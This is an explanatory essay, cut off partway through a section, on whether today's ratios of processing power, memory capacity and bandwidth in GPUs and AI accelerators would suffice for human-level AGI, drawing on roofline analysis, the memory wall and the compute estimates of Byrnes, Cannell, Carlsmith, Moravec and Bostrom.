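# Whether today's ratios of processing power to memory to bandwidth are adequate for human-level AGI

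## What the ratios are, and what the two sides claim

Human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do the range of intellectual work a capable human can. People who forecast when such a system might exist, or what it might cost to run, often start from computer hardware, and most of them count how many additions and multiplications a machine can perform each second. But a computer also has to store and move data, and its designers decide how to divide silicon, money and electricity among these jobs. Writers on AI disagree about whether today's proportions would suit a human-level system. Some hold that machines already on sale have enough processing power, memory and bandwidth, in roughly the right proportions. Others hold that arithmetic speed has outgrown data transfer so much that a machine with enough arithmetic for human-level AGI would spend nearly all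 its time waiting for data.

### Four quantities and one graphics card

Processing power is the number of operations a machine can perform per second. It is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in a format like scientific notation. Memory capacity is the number of bytes the machine can hold where its processor can reach them quickly (a byte is eight binary digits, enough for one low-precision number). Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can travel between that memory and the processor. Interconnect bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can travel from one processor to another, which matters when a job is too big for one chip.

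The Nvidia RTX 4090 is a convenient example because people on both sides have argued about it and its figures are easy to work with. It is a graphics processor (GPU) for gaming computers, which went on sale in October 2022 at $1,599, according to Guru3D's *Undervolting the Yeston GeForce RTX 4070 Ti*. GPUs are one kind of accelerator, a chip specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. The card is now four years old, and data-centre accelerators have several times its memory. The first five rows below are based on Nvidia's specifications, and the last two are calculated from them by division.

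| Quantity | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|
| Processing power, 32-bit numbers | 82.6 trillion FLOP/s |
| Processing power, 8-bit numbers | 660.6 trillion FLOP/s |
| Memory capacity | 24 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,008 GB/s |
| Link to the rest of the computer (PCIe Gen 4) | about 32 GB/s each way |
| Machine balance | 82 operations per byte (32-bit) or 655 (8-bit) |
| Sweep time | 24 milliseconds |

Machine balance is peak operations per second divided by memory bandwidth. It is the number of operations the chip could perform in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Sweep time is memory capacity divided by memory bandwidth, or the time the machine takes to read its whole memory once. The RTX 4090 can do that about 42 times a second.

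The card has two balances because it has separate circuits, called tensor cores, that multiply blocks of low-precision numbers much faster than its general-purpose circuits handle 32-bit ones. NVIDIA also advertises 1,321 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a figure that counts the speedup from a feature for skipping zeros, which gives a third balance of about 1,310. Correct ratios for the same card can therefore differ sixteen-fold. Neural networks mostly run well at low precision, so the higher figures are usually the relevant ones for AI, but low precision also makes each number smaller, so the same bandwidth carries more of them.

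The same division works for the links between processors. For the RTX 4090, it gives about 2,600 operations (32-bit) per byte sent over its link. Large AI machines have much faster links and much faster arithmetic, but their ratios are similar. MaxText's *Customizing model configs for TPUs*, part of the documentation for a Google library that trains language models, gives 2,550 for Google's v5p accelerator when the chips exchange data along one dimension of their network, and 5,100 for the later Trillium. For the v5p's own memory, the ratio is about 166 operations per byte, so the chip can move about fifteen times as many bytes per second to and from its own memory as it can exchange with neighbouring chips along that dimension.

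Latency is the delay between a request for data and the arrival of the first byte. For the main memory of a card like the RTX 4090, it is a few hundred nanoseconds, and in 300 nanoseconds the card could perform about 25 million 32-bit operations. GPUs hide the delay by keeping many requests under way at once, so that bytes arrive in a steady stream. This works only if the bytes a program will need can be identified well in advance. Designers can increase bandwidth by adding wires and memory chips, but latency is much harder to reduce, and a computation in which each step depends on the last incurs the delay at every step.

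### The roofline

Whether a given balance is good or bad depends on the program. The property that matters is the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it fetches from memory. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, put the relation between program and machine into one formula:

attainable speed = min(peak FLOP/s, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

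On a graph of speed against intensity, this is a line that rises and then goes flat, hence the name. It flattens where intensity equals machine balance. Below that intensity, memory limits the speed, so adding arithmetic units doesn't make a program faster. Programs above it are limited by the arithmetic units and don't benefit from more bandwidth. A program with an intensity of 1 would run on the RTX 4090 at about a trillion operations per second, or 1.2% of the 32-bit peak. It would need an intensity of 82 to reach the peak.

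Williams and colleagues used the example of a two-core AMD Opteron processor with a peak of 17.6 billion FLOP/s and a measured bandwidth of 15 GB/s. Its corner was at about 1, so a program with an intensity of 2 could reach the processor's peak. The same program would reach 2.4% of the 32-bit peak on the RTX 4090, a small sign of how far the balance has shifted.

Williams and colleagues preferred the term "operational intensity" because "arithmetic intensity" had been based on traffic between the processor and its cache (the small, fast store on the chip), and they wanted to count only traffic to and from main memory. Writers on neural networks now mostly say "arithmetic intensity" when they mean operational intensity.

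The formula gives a ceiling, and real programs often fall well short of it. The Opteron reached its 15 GB/s only after careful tuning; when reading memory in order was the only optimization, it reached 2.7 GB/s. The formula also omits memory capacity. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook on running large models, adds capacity as a third bound beside arithmetic and bandwidth, since a model that does not fit in memory has to be stored somewhere slower.

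### Two kinds of multiplication

Nearly all the work in a neural network is multiplication by matrices (grids of numbers), and there are two cases, with very different intensities.

Take two matrices, each with N rows and N columns, and multiply them. The result has N² entries. Each entry takes N multiplications and about N additions, so the whole job takes about 2N³ operations. The machine has to read two matrices and write one, which is 3N² numbers. Dividing, it performs 2N/3 operations per number moved, and this grows with N. For N = 1,000 it comes to 667 operations per number. At one byte per number that is just above the RTX 4090's 8-bit balance of 655, so the card could in principle run at full speed. At four bytes per number it is 167 operations per byte, about twice what the 32-bit balance demands. (The sum assumes that each number makes the trip only once, which requires somewhere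 on the chip to keep it in the meantime. Three such matrices of 32-bit numbers take up 12 MB, and the card has a 72 MB cache.)

Multiplying a single vector, a list of N numbers, by one of those matrices takes about 2N² operations. But the machine has to fetch all N² numbers in the matrix, and it uses each for only one multiplication and one addition. The intensity is therefore about 2 operations per number, regardless of N. At one byte per number, the RTX 4090 can perform about 2 trillion operations per second on this job, or 0.3% of its peak of 660 trillion.

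Multiplying by a sparse matrix, in which most entries are zero, can involve even fewer operations per byte, because the machine must also fetch the positions of the non-zero entries. Williams and colleagues put the intensity of multiplying a vector by a sparse matrix at 0.17 to 0.25 operations per byte for the high-precision numbers they used. This matters for comparisons with the brain, whose wiring is very sparse.

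Running a neural network for one user mostly consists of multiplying vectors by matrices. The network stores what it has learned as weights, arranged in matrices, and each layer multiplies a vector of numbers by its weights. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it cannot start the next token until it has the last one, so an ordinary model must read all its weights from memory again for each token. Suppose the model has 20 billion weights of one byte each, which nearly fills the RTX 4090. Each token takes about 40 billion operations, which the card could do in 0.06 milliseconds, but fetching the weights takes 20 milliseconds. The user therefore gets at most 50 tokens a second, even if the arithmetic units are made ten times faster. Beren (2023), in *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture*, makes the same observation about neural networks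 generally. Each weight is used in a multiplication, an addition and perhaps one further step, and these are minor compared with fetching the weight.

Several methods get round this by turning the vector into a matrix, so that each weight is used in more calculations each time it is fetched from memory. An operator can run many users' requests together, which is called batching. A model can process a long question much faster than it can write the answer, because all the words of the question are available from the start. Image-recognition networks apply the same few weights at every point of a picture. The AI writer Jacob Cannell discusses these methods at length in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022). He thinks the image-recognition method fails for roughly half of what the brain does, such as planning, language and the manipulation of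 symbols, because these tasks have no map of similar inputs to apply the same weights across. Much of the dispute is about how much of a human-level system's work would allow this sort of reuse, which is still an open question.

### The two positions

Some writers think a present-day machine has enough processing power, memory and bandwidth for human-level AGI. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued this in the most detail. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) called the RTX 4090's trillion bytes per second "plenty" for one mind at human speed, arguing that an adult brain stores so little information that the card could read through all of it many times a second. By human-level AGI, Byrnes means a system that could invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could, which is a stricter standard than usual. The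 estimate also allows for a few years of software improvement after people first learn how to build such a system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Byrnes quotes, would not be surprised if human ingenuity could eventually fit AGI onto a home computer from 1995, but that might take a hundred years or a thousand, and Byrnes knew of no written justification for this view. *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* (2026), a post about legal limits on hardware, lists its own author with Byrnes and Yudkowsky as people who have estimated that a current high-end personal computer can probably run AGI.

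None of them depends on the ratio being good. If a mind needs little enough processing power, memory and bandwidth, even a badly unbalanced machine will be adequate, because it will have enough of its scarcest resource.

The other side holds that the ratio is the problem. Cannell argues that AGI on GPUs would run short of memory and memory bandwidth long before it ran short of arithmetic. Cannell calculates that a GPU of 2022 could perform about 1,000 low-precision operations in the time it took to fetch one byte, whereas the brain's ratio is near one to one, because a synapse (the junction between two nerve cells) both stores a value and computes with it. Beren blames the von Neumann architecture, the standard design in which processor and memory are separate and data must travel between them. The resulting limit on speed is called the von Neumann bottleneck. Beren thinks Nvidia's H100,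 a data-centre accelerator, easily matches the brain in FLOP/s, but that its 80 GB of memory compares poorly with the brain's 1 to 10 trillion synapses, all of which can be active at once. That synapse count looks too low. Joseph Carlsmith, who surveyed the evidence for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, puts it at 100 to 1,000 trillion, which would make the shortfall worse. Dettmers's essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, which argues from the physical reality of computation, is more pessimistic still.

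Byrnes and Cannell quote the same bandwidth for the same card, and in Byrnes's post and Cannell's replies to it, they roughly agree that about 100 trillion signals cross the brain's synapses each second. They disagree about how many bytes a machine would have to fetch to do the equivalent work. Byrnes counts the information a person has learned, in compressed form. Cannell thinks a circuit that is efficient to run is never also compact to store, and so counts the synapses.

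### Adequate for what?

"Adequate" could mean that a machine can run a human-level system at all, that it can run one mind at human speed, or that it can do so at a competitive price. People in this debate do not always say which they mean.

Bandwidth hardly affects feasibility, because a machine with too little of it produces the same answers later. Memory capacity matters more, though an operator willing to accept slower operation could keep part of the system on disk. Cannell does not deny feasibility in this sense, and expected early AGI to need roughly 100 to 1,000 high-end GPUs, which is a small cluster by 2026 standards.

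Memory bandwidth limits how fast a single mind can think, because its thoughts come in sequence and each step has to wait for its data. Adding cards helps, up to a point. If an operator splits the weights among ten cards, each card reads only a tenth of them, which takes a tenth of the time. But the cards then have to exchange results at every layer, so interconnect bandwidth and latency begin to limit speed. A large enough cluster can therefore make up for low memory bandwidth only if its links have high bandwidth and low latency.

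Cost depends on how many expensive parts stand idle. Cannell thinks a cluster of 1,000 GPUs could run 100 to 1,000 agents at human speed or faster, which is one to ten GPUs per agent. This requires the agents to share most of their memories and skills, so that each fetched weight serves many of them. If they differed as much as people do, they could not share weights this way, and the cost of each agent would rise steeply. Byrnes notes that in early 2023 anyone could rent eight linked A100 accelerators for under $10 an hour, so a von Neumann-level mind would be remarkably cheap even if the hardware estimate were ten times too low. Cannell's view that the ratio is wasteful is consistent with Byrnes's view that the waste would hardly matter.

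Byrnes's estimate is also about running an AGI, not training one. Training sets the network's weights by showing it examples and adjusting the weights after each batch. The examples exist beforehand, so the machine can process many at once, and the work is mostly matrix-matrix multiplication with high intensity. Cannell describes the transformer, the design behind current language models, as a way of handling about a thousand time steps in parallel. Memory bandwidth is thus less of a problem in training, but interconnect bandwidth may be more of one, because a large training run spreads over thousands of processors that must keep exchanging results. A machine whose ratios suit training could therefore be poorly suited to serving a single user.

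Training an AI model also takes far more computation than running it. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives the example of the image classifier ResNet-152, which takes about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. The gap is much smaller for people. Byrnes notes that a person's brain does about twenty times as much computation in becoming a competent engineer by age twenty as it does in one year of engineering. Holden Karnofsky, apparently extrapolating from language models, suggested that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million. Byrnes has no firm explanation for the difference.

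Byrnes expects that a real AGI would have to keep learning while it worked, which would blur the line between training and running. Humans learn this way, from one experience at a time, but it is awkward for a machine. Updating an N by N matrix of weights after a single experience takes about 2N² operations, and the machine has to read all N² weights and write them back, so it performs about one operation per number moved, half as many as in vector-matrix multiplication.

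### Why forecasters care

Forecasts of AGI mostly measure hardware in FLOP/s alone, leaving out memory and bandwidth. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, which Byrnes discusses, asked how many FLOP/s a human-parity AGI would use five years after its first demonstration, and the median answer from 108 forecasters was 3 × 10¹⁷. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* treats peak operations per second as the quantity that matters for predicting progress. It multiplies this by training time, the number of processors and the utilisation rate, which is the share of the time the processors are computing. Delays from memory and communication are counted only as lower utilisation. This is reasonable if utilisation stays fairly constant, but not if it falls as processing power outgrows memory and bandwidth, or if it is far lower for an AGI than for the programs used to measure it.

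Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software. This estimate assumes enough memory and bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units busy. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) says that the focus on FLOP/s "is narrow", and the full report calls it a "key limitation". The full report also warns that its estimates do not show which real computers would be adequate.

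The assumption can lead a forecaster who looks only at FLOP/s to underestimate the hardware needed. Such a forecaster would always count two RTX 4090s as enough for 10¹⁵ operations per second, because together they exceed that rate at 8-bit precision. But if the work were all vector-matrix multiplication, at 2 operations per byte, it would need 5 × 10¹⁴ bytes per second, the bandwidth of about 500 cards. Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 operations for each signal that crosses a synapse; at 100 operations per byte fetched, ten cards would have enough bandwidth.

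## How the ratios have changed since the first computers, and why

Counting only operations per second used to be a sensible shortcut, because faster computers reliably came with more memory. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) wrote that the earliest electronic computers had a few thousand bytes of memory and did a few thousand calculations a second. A medium-sized machine of 1980 had a million bytes and did a million calculations a second. For supercomputers, both figures were about a billion in 1990 and a trillion by the late 1990s. That is one megabyte for each MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec divided memory by speed to get a "time constant", roughly how long a computer takes to run once through its memory, which came to about one second.

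Moravec argued that customers kept the ratio in place by asking whether their next dollar would be better spent on speed or on memory. The early Apple Macintoshes all ran at half a MIPS. The 1984 original had an eighth of a megabyte, giving it a time constant of a quarter of a second. It seemed very fast but could only run small programs. A Macintosh with half a megabyte (one second) ran larger programs at a tolerable speed. With one megabyte it was verging on slow, and with four (eight seconds) it was intolerably slow, so Apple soon put a faster processor in the same case.

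Moravec thought the brain had the same ratio, one megabyte per MIPS. He estimated that matching a whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, based on a comparison of the retina with robot vision programs, and 100 million megabytes, based on 100 trillion synapses at one byte each. He predicted that cheap machines would have this much speed and memory in the 2020s. The RTX 4090 gaming card performs 82.6 trillion operations per second, about 83% of the speed he estimated if one floating-point operation counts as one instruction, but it has about one four-thousandth of the memory.

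The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same rule to justify leaving memory out of his forecast in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which estimates the hardware needed to match one human brain. Bostrom multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and got about 10¹⁷ operations per second. At one byte per synapse, the brain would store only 5 × 10¹⁴ bytes. Computers had about 1 byte of memory for each operation per second, so one that was fast enough would have about 200 times the memory it needed. Efficient programs might cut the speed requirement a thousandfold, making memory the larger requirement, but Bostrom expected them to save memory as well, and decided to "focus on speed as the critical parameter".

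Neither Moravec nor Bostrom treated bandwidth as a separate quantity. Moravec's time constant equals the sweep time only if the machine can fetch about one byte per operation. The two-core Opteron in the roofline paper could still roughly do this, but current machines fall far short of it.

### The memory wall

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) traces warnings about memory bandwidth back to John Ousterhout, who found in 1990 that it was not keeping up with processors. In 1995 William Wulf and Sally McKee named the problem the memory wall. Suppose 80% of the data a program needs is already in the cache, and the other 20% has to come from main memory. The processor then needs one item from main memory for every five it uses. If a fetch takes longer than five clock cycles, the processor waits, and a faster processor just waits for more cycles. Wulf and McKee pointed out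 that processors and memory were both improving exponentially, but processors were improving faster, so the gap between them was growing exponentially too.

Gholami and colleagues measured how quickly server hardware improved over 20 years. Peak arithmetic speed grew 3.0-fold every two years (about 60,000-fold in total), memory bandwidth 1.6-fold (about 100-fold) and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold (about 30-fold). The number of operations a machine could do per byte fetched from memory therefore rose about 600-fold, doubling roughly every two years, and the number per byte sent between processors rose about 2,000-fold. The memory capacity of a single GPU doubled every two years, so it also fell behind arithmetic speed, but by less than bandwidth did.

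### Accelerators since 2017

The table below gives the manufacturers' specifications for leading accelerators. Speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic on the chips' matrix circuits, excluding any speedup from skipping zeros. Link bandwidth is the total in both directions over the fast links to neighbouring accelerators.

| Accelerator | Year | Peak speed, 16-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Link bandwidth | Balance (operations per byte) | Sweep time |
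|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 125 | 16 GB | 0.9 TB/s | 0.3 TB/s | 139 | 18 ms |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 40 GB | 1.56 TB/s | 0.6 TB/s | 201 | 26 ms |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 295 | 24 ms |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 313 | 24 ms |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 208 | 15 ms |
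| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 5,000 | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 215 | 19 ms |

The B200 row takes its figures from CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, which compares the two Nvidia generations. The Rubin figures come from Nvidia, which said in its results of 17 November 2026 that its 72-chip Rubin system had shipped. AMD launched the MI455X in July 2026, and the figure for the chip's link bandwidth comes from a comparison by xpu.pub.

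At 16 bits, the ratio of processing speed to memory bandwidth more than doubled between 2017 and 2024 and then fell by a third. Nvidia's latest generation has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of the previous one but only 1.6 times the 16-bit speed, and AMD's changed by similar amounts. The ratio for Google's accelerators has been just as erratic, going from 77 for the TPU v2 of 2017 to 224 for the v4, 166 for the v5p and 312 for the v7 of 2025. These changes don't appear to fit a ratio that doubles every two years.

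Sweep time has hardly changed, because accelerator makers add bandwidth mainly by adding or improving stacks of memory chips, which also increases capacity. Moravec's ratio, however, stopped holding long ago. Rubin has 288 GB for 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which gives a time constant of 72 microseconds instead of a second. Including the slower memory attached to the ordinary processors in the same rack would raise this to about 260 microseconds. Bostrom's conclusion is now reversed, because reaching 10¹⁷ operations per second would take 25 Rubins, while holding 5 × 10¹⁴ bytes would take about 1,700.

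Moravec listed some exceptions to the rule, including video processors, which had many MIPS for each megabyte. GPUs descend from this sort of chip, so the ratio stopped holding partly because AI moved from general-purpose computers to hardware that had never followed the rule.

### How much of the change is lower precision?

Accelerator makers have also been adding circuits for ever shorter numbers. Gholami and colleagues credit the move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic with more than a tenfold increase in computing capability. The shortest floating-point format on leading chips has since shrunk from 16 bits to 8 and then 4. The balance has risen much more steeply at the shortest available format than at 16 bits. But shorter numbers also take fewer bytes, so the fairer measure is how many operations a chip can do for each number it fetches.

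| Accelerator | Shortest floating-point format | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Operations per byte | Operations per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 16 bits | 125 | 139 | 278 |
| A100 | 16 bits | 312 | 201 | 401 |
| H100 | 8 bits | 1,979 | 591 | 591 |
| B200 | 4 bits | 10,000 | 1,250 | 625 |
| Rubin | 4 bits | 35,000 | 1,823 | 911 |
| MI455X | 4 bits | 40,300 | 1,730 | 865 |

From the V100 to Rubin, operations per byte rose thirteen-fold, close to the trend that Gholami and colleagues found. A factor of four comes from storing each number in a quarter as many bits, which doesn't hurt programs that can use the shorter numbers. The remaining factor of about 3.3 is a real decline in the supply of data relative to arithmetic, though much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

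Shortening numbers still speeds up arithmetic more than data transfer, because a multiplier is roughly a grid that combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other. Halving the length of both numbers shrinks the grid to about a quarter, so about four times as many multipliers fit in the same area, while the same wires carry only twice as many numbers. The MI455X does four times as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* reports that AMD quadrupled peak speed over the previous model at 8 and 4 bits, but only doubled it in most other formats. Memory bandwidth rose 2.9-fold. The ratio of bandwidth to processing power therefore fell for programs that use short numbers and rose for programs that need longer ones.

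Gholami and colleagues wrote that a model can run with 4-bit weights relatively easily and with little loss of accuracy, but that training with much less than 16 bits is hard. NVIDIA now quotes a 4-bit speed for training as well.

The bandwidth of the links between chips has fallen further behind processing power. At 16 bits, the V100 could do about 420 operations for each byte its links carried, and Rubin can do about 1,330. With each chip using its shortest number format, Rubin's links can carry about one-seventh as many numbers per operation as the V100's could.

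Manufacturers' specifications can also overstate bandwidth. When Nvidia presented Rubin in January 2026, it listed 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s over the chip's links. By November it had lowered these figures to 19.2 and 3 TB/s and left the arithmetic speed unchanged, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, a Hungarian news report. That raised the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth by 15% at every precision before most customers had seen the chip. For the version with eight GPUs per machine, Nvidia cut the memory bandwidth figure by 26%.

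### Why moving data is harder than computing

The energy needed to move a bit grows with distance, because a wire acts like a capacitor and changing its signal means charging or discharging its whole length. Delay grows even faster, because a longer wire also has more resistance. Doubling the length of a plain wire quadruples the delay. Designers put amplifiers along the wire to reduce this to a doubling, but the amplifiers use energy too. When transistors shrink, the wires inside a multiplier shrink with them and arithmetic takes less energy, but the distance from the processor to its memory chips stays about the same.

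According to Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, fetching 64 bits from a separate memory chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) of energy, compared with a few picojoules for a floating-point operation. Reading from a cache on the same chip takes roughly 10 to 100 picojoules, depending on the cache's size and distance. These figures are for chips made over a decade ago, but Patel and Singh say the gap has not narrowed in proportion to how much logic has shrunk.

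At 1,300 picojoules per 8 bytes, Rubin's memory traffic of 19.2 TB/s would use about 3,100 watts. High-bandwidth memory uses perhaps a quarter as much energy per access because its stacks sit right beside the processor, so the figure falls to about 780 watts. To match Moravec's old ratio of one byte fetched for every 16-bit operation, the chip would need 4,000 TB/s and about 160 kilowatts, more than a hundred households use on average. This is a rough estimate from old numbers, but even with a tenfold improvement, one chip's memory traffic would use 16 kilowatts.

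The same effect shows up at longer distances. A Rubin chip can exchange 19.2 TB/s with its own memory, 3 TB/s with the other chips in its rack, and 0.45 TB/s with the network outside.

#### Area and edge

Arithmetic units fill a chip's area, but most of the wires to its memory leave across its edge. Doubling the length of each side makes room for four times as many arithmetic units but only twice as many wires. Shrinking the transistors has a similar effect, because the contacts that join one chip to another shrink much more slowly. Cannell makes the general point that bandwidth grows with one dimension fewer than computation. In a solid block of circuitry, bandwidth would grow with surface area and computation with volume.

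AMD's latest chip shows how chipmakers counter this. It has twelve stacks of memory instead of eight, and its memory connection is 24,576 bits wide, three times the width of the previous one. Each wire carries 7.6 billion bits per second, down from 8 billion, so ServeTheHome attributes the entire gain in bandwidth to the extra width. This approach works as long as there is room around the processor for more stacks.

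Cannell's argument is right about the geometry, but how much the geometry limits performance depends on the program. Two large matrices can be multiplied in square blocks, each b numbers on a side, which are stored on the chip while the machine works on them. Loading two blocks brings in 2b² numbers and allows about 2b³ operations, or b operations per number. If the chip's sides double, it has four times the room for on-chip memory, so b can double and each number fetched supports twice as many operations. This exactly makes up for the lost bandwidth. Matrix-matrix multiplication can therefore keep a larger chip busy, provided that on-chip memory grows along with arithmetic capacity. Multiplying one vector by a matrix does not benefit in this way, because it uses each weight only once, however large the chip is.

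#### Two kinds of memory

On-chip memory has not kept up with processing power because its cells have nearly stopped shrinking. These static memory (SRAM) cells typically use six transistors per bit. When TSMC moved from its 5-nanometre chipmaking process to the main version of its 3-nanometre process, logic became much denser, but the SRAM cell stayed the same size. Google's TPU 8i, a chip designed for running models, has an unusually large 384 MB of SRAM, while the memory stacks beside it hold 288 GB, 750 times as much.

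Those stacks contain dynamic memory (DRAM), which needs only one transistor and one capacitor per bit, so it is far denser. But good DRAM and good logic need different manufacturing processes. A memory cell has to hold its charge for milliseconds, so it needs a tall capacitor and a transistor that leaks very little. A processor needs fast transistors, which leak more, and many layers of wiring. Manufacturers therefore make the two on separate production lines and join them afterwards, so data must cross from one chip to another.

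Latency is even harder to improve than bandwidth. To read a DRAM cell, the memory chip has to detect a tiny charge on a long shared wire and amplify it, which takes many clock cycles however wide the connection is. High-bandwidth memory does this no faster than ordinary memory.

Engineers could get round the edge problem by stacking memory directly on top of the processor, so that connections cover the chip's whole face. Bandwidth would then grow with area, as arithmetic capacity does. The main obstacle is heat, because the processor gives off hundreds of watts and DRAM loses its charge faster when hot.

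### An accident or an optimum?

Moravec's question about how to spend the next dollar can explain both the old ratio and the new ones. When arithmetic becomes cheap compared with bandwidth, it makes sense to buy more arithmetic units even if they are often idle, so low utilisation is poor evidence that designers have got the ratio wrong. Suppose a chip spends three quarters of its time waiting for memory and a quarter calculating, and that doubling its arithmetic units adds 5% to the price. The doubled chip works 14% faster, so it is worth buying, although its units are busy only a seventh of the time.

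There is some direct evidence that designers choose the ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth on purpose. In 2026 Google introduced two accelerators, the TPU 8t for training models and the 8i for running them. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives the 8t a 4-bit speed of 12.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 6.5 TB/s, or 1,930 operations per byte. The 8i has less arithmetic and more bandwidth, which gives 1,174 operations per byte. A company that was simply adding as much arithmetic as it could would not have designed the 8i this way. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* says that the company sized the 8i's on-chip memory to fit the working notes a model keeps on the text so far, and set network bandwidth by what training a trillion-weight model requires. This is marketing, but the specifications are consistent with it.

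The 4-bit balances of Rubin, the MI455X and the TPU 8t are also within about 12% of one another. This may be because the three companies measured similar programs, but they also depend on the same few suppliers of high-bandwidth memory and face the same limits on how much of it fits around a chip. These shared constraints make the similarity weaker evidence that the balances suit the programs.

The counterargument is that buyers are choosing hardware for programs that were themselves shaped by earlier hardware. Gholami and colleagues complain that accelerator designers have concentrated on peak arithmetic, making it difficult to explore models limited by bandwidth, such as neural networks that operate on graphs. Researchers concentrate on models that suit GPUs, and designers then build the next GPU for those models. The resulting chip could be the best available for today's customers and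 still be a poor guide to what AGI would need. Gholami and colleagues think designers could give up some peak speed for a better ratio of processing power to bandwidth. Ordinary processors already do much better than GPUs on bandwidth-limited problems, at about a tenth of the peak speed, which leaves a wide range of possible designs between the two.

If buyers would pay for more memory but can't get it, today's ratio reflects what memory makers can produce rather than what suits the work. Patel and Singh cite a projection by the International Energy Agency that the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which began in 2025, will last until at least the end of 2027. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* said that the shortage had led Nvidia to try out versions of its next chip with as little as 192 GB, less than Rubin has now.

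Offering a chip with half the arithmetic capacity and the same memory system could help tell these explanations apart. If the present ratio is an optimum, the chip would have to be noticeably cheaper to sell at all. If the ratio is an accident, customers whose work is limited by bandwidth would pay nearly the full price, and the maker could keep the saving or spend it on more memory. Google's 8i goes a little way in this direction. Nvidia has gone further by selling racks of a different chip, the Groq 3 LPX, to work alongside Rubin when running very large models.

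Even if today's ratios were optimal, they would be optimal for the work customers have now, which is mostly training transformers and serving them to many users at once. An AGI that kept changing its own weights as it learned would get much less use out of each weight it fetched, so its buyers would want a far lower ratio of processing power to memory bandwidth. When memory is on separate chips, the energy needed to move data limits how far designers could lower that ratio.

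## The case that a gaming computer is already balanced well enough

A poor ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth does no harm if the job is small enough, and Steven Byrnes thinks that running a human-level mind is a small job. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he gave a 75% probability that one January 2023 gaming computer with an RTX 4090 would be enough to run a human-level AGI at human speed. He gave 85% to the weaker claim that a high-end gaming computer on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster.

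Both probabilities assume that people already know how to build such an AGI and have spent about three years making it more efficient. The estimate is about what the hardware could do with the right program, so doubts that anyone will write that program soon don't count against it. Byrnes also asks readers to treat every number as a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that aims only for the right order of magnitude.

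The argument treats the brain's own computation as an upper bound on what AGI needs, since that amount is evidently enough for the brain. Byrnes mostly rejects the view that AGI will easily beat the brain's efficiency, which some people hold because evolution hardly selected for writing code or inventing technology. He thinks leaving out things an AGI doesn't need, such as a sense of smell, would save perhaps a factor of two. He also mostly rejects the view that AGI will fall far short of the brain's efficiency for a long time because evolution has filled the brain with finely tuned machinery. He thinks a small team could work out the fine tuning by trial and error.

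### Processing power

Byrnes starts from the report by Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith relies most on a "mechanistic method", which adds up the arithmetic needed to reproduce the signals that brain cells send one another. A neuron (nerve cell) signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, or spike. The spike travels to the neuron's synapses, and at each one it raises or lowers the voltage of the cell on the other side. The arithmetic for these signals is:

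FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

Carlsmith estimates how many signals cross the brain's synapses each second by multiplying 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. Earlier estimates, including Bostrom's, often assumed 100 spikes a second, but Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie that even 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Each signal takes 1 FLOP if it only requires adding the synapse's strength to the receiving cell's voltage. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP allows for more elaborate models, such as Sarpeshkar's, which uses 40 FLOP to represent how the effect of each spike rises and fades.

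Carlsmith budgets separately for computing when each neuron fires. In his shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons, which again totals 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks that learning probably fits within the same range and that the brain's other kinds of signal add little.

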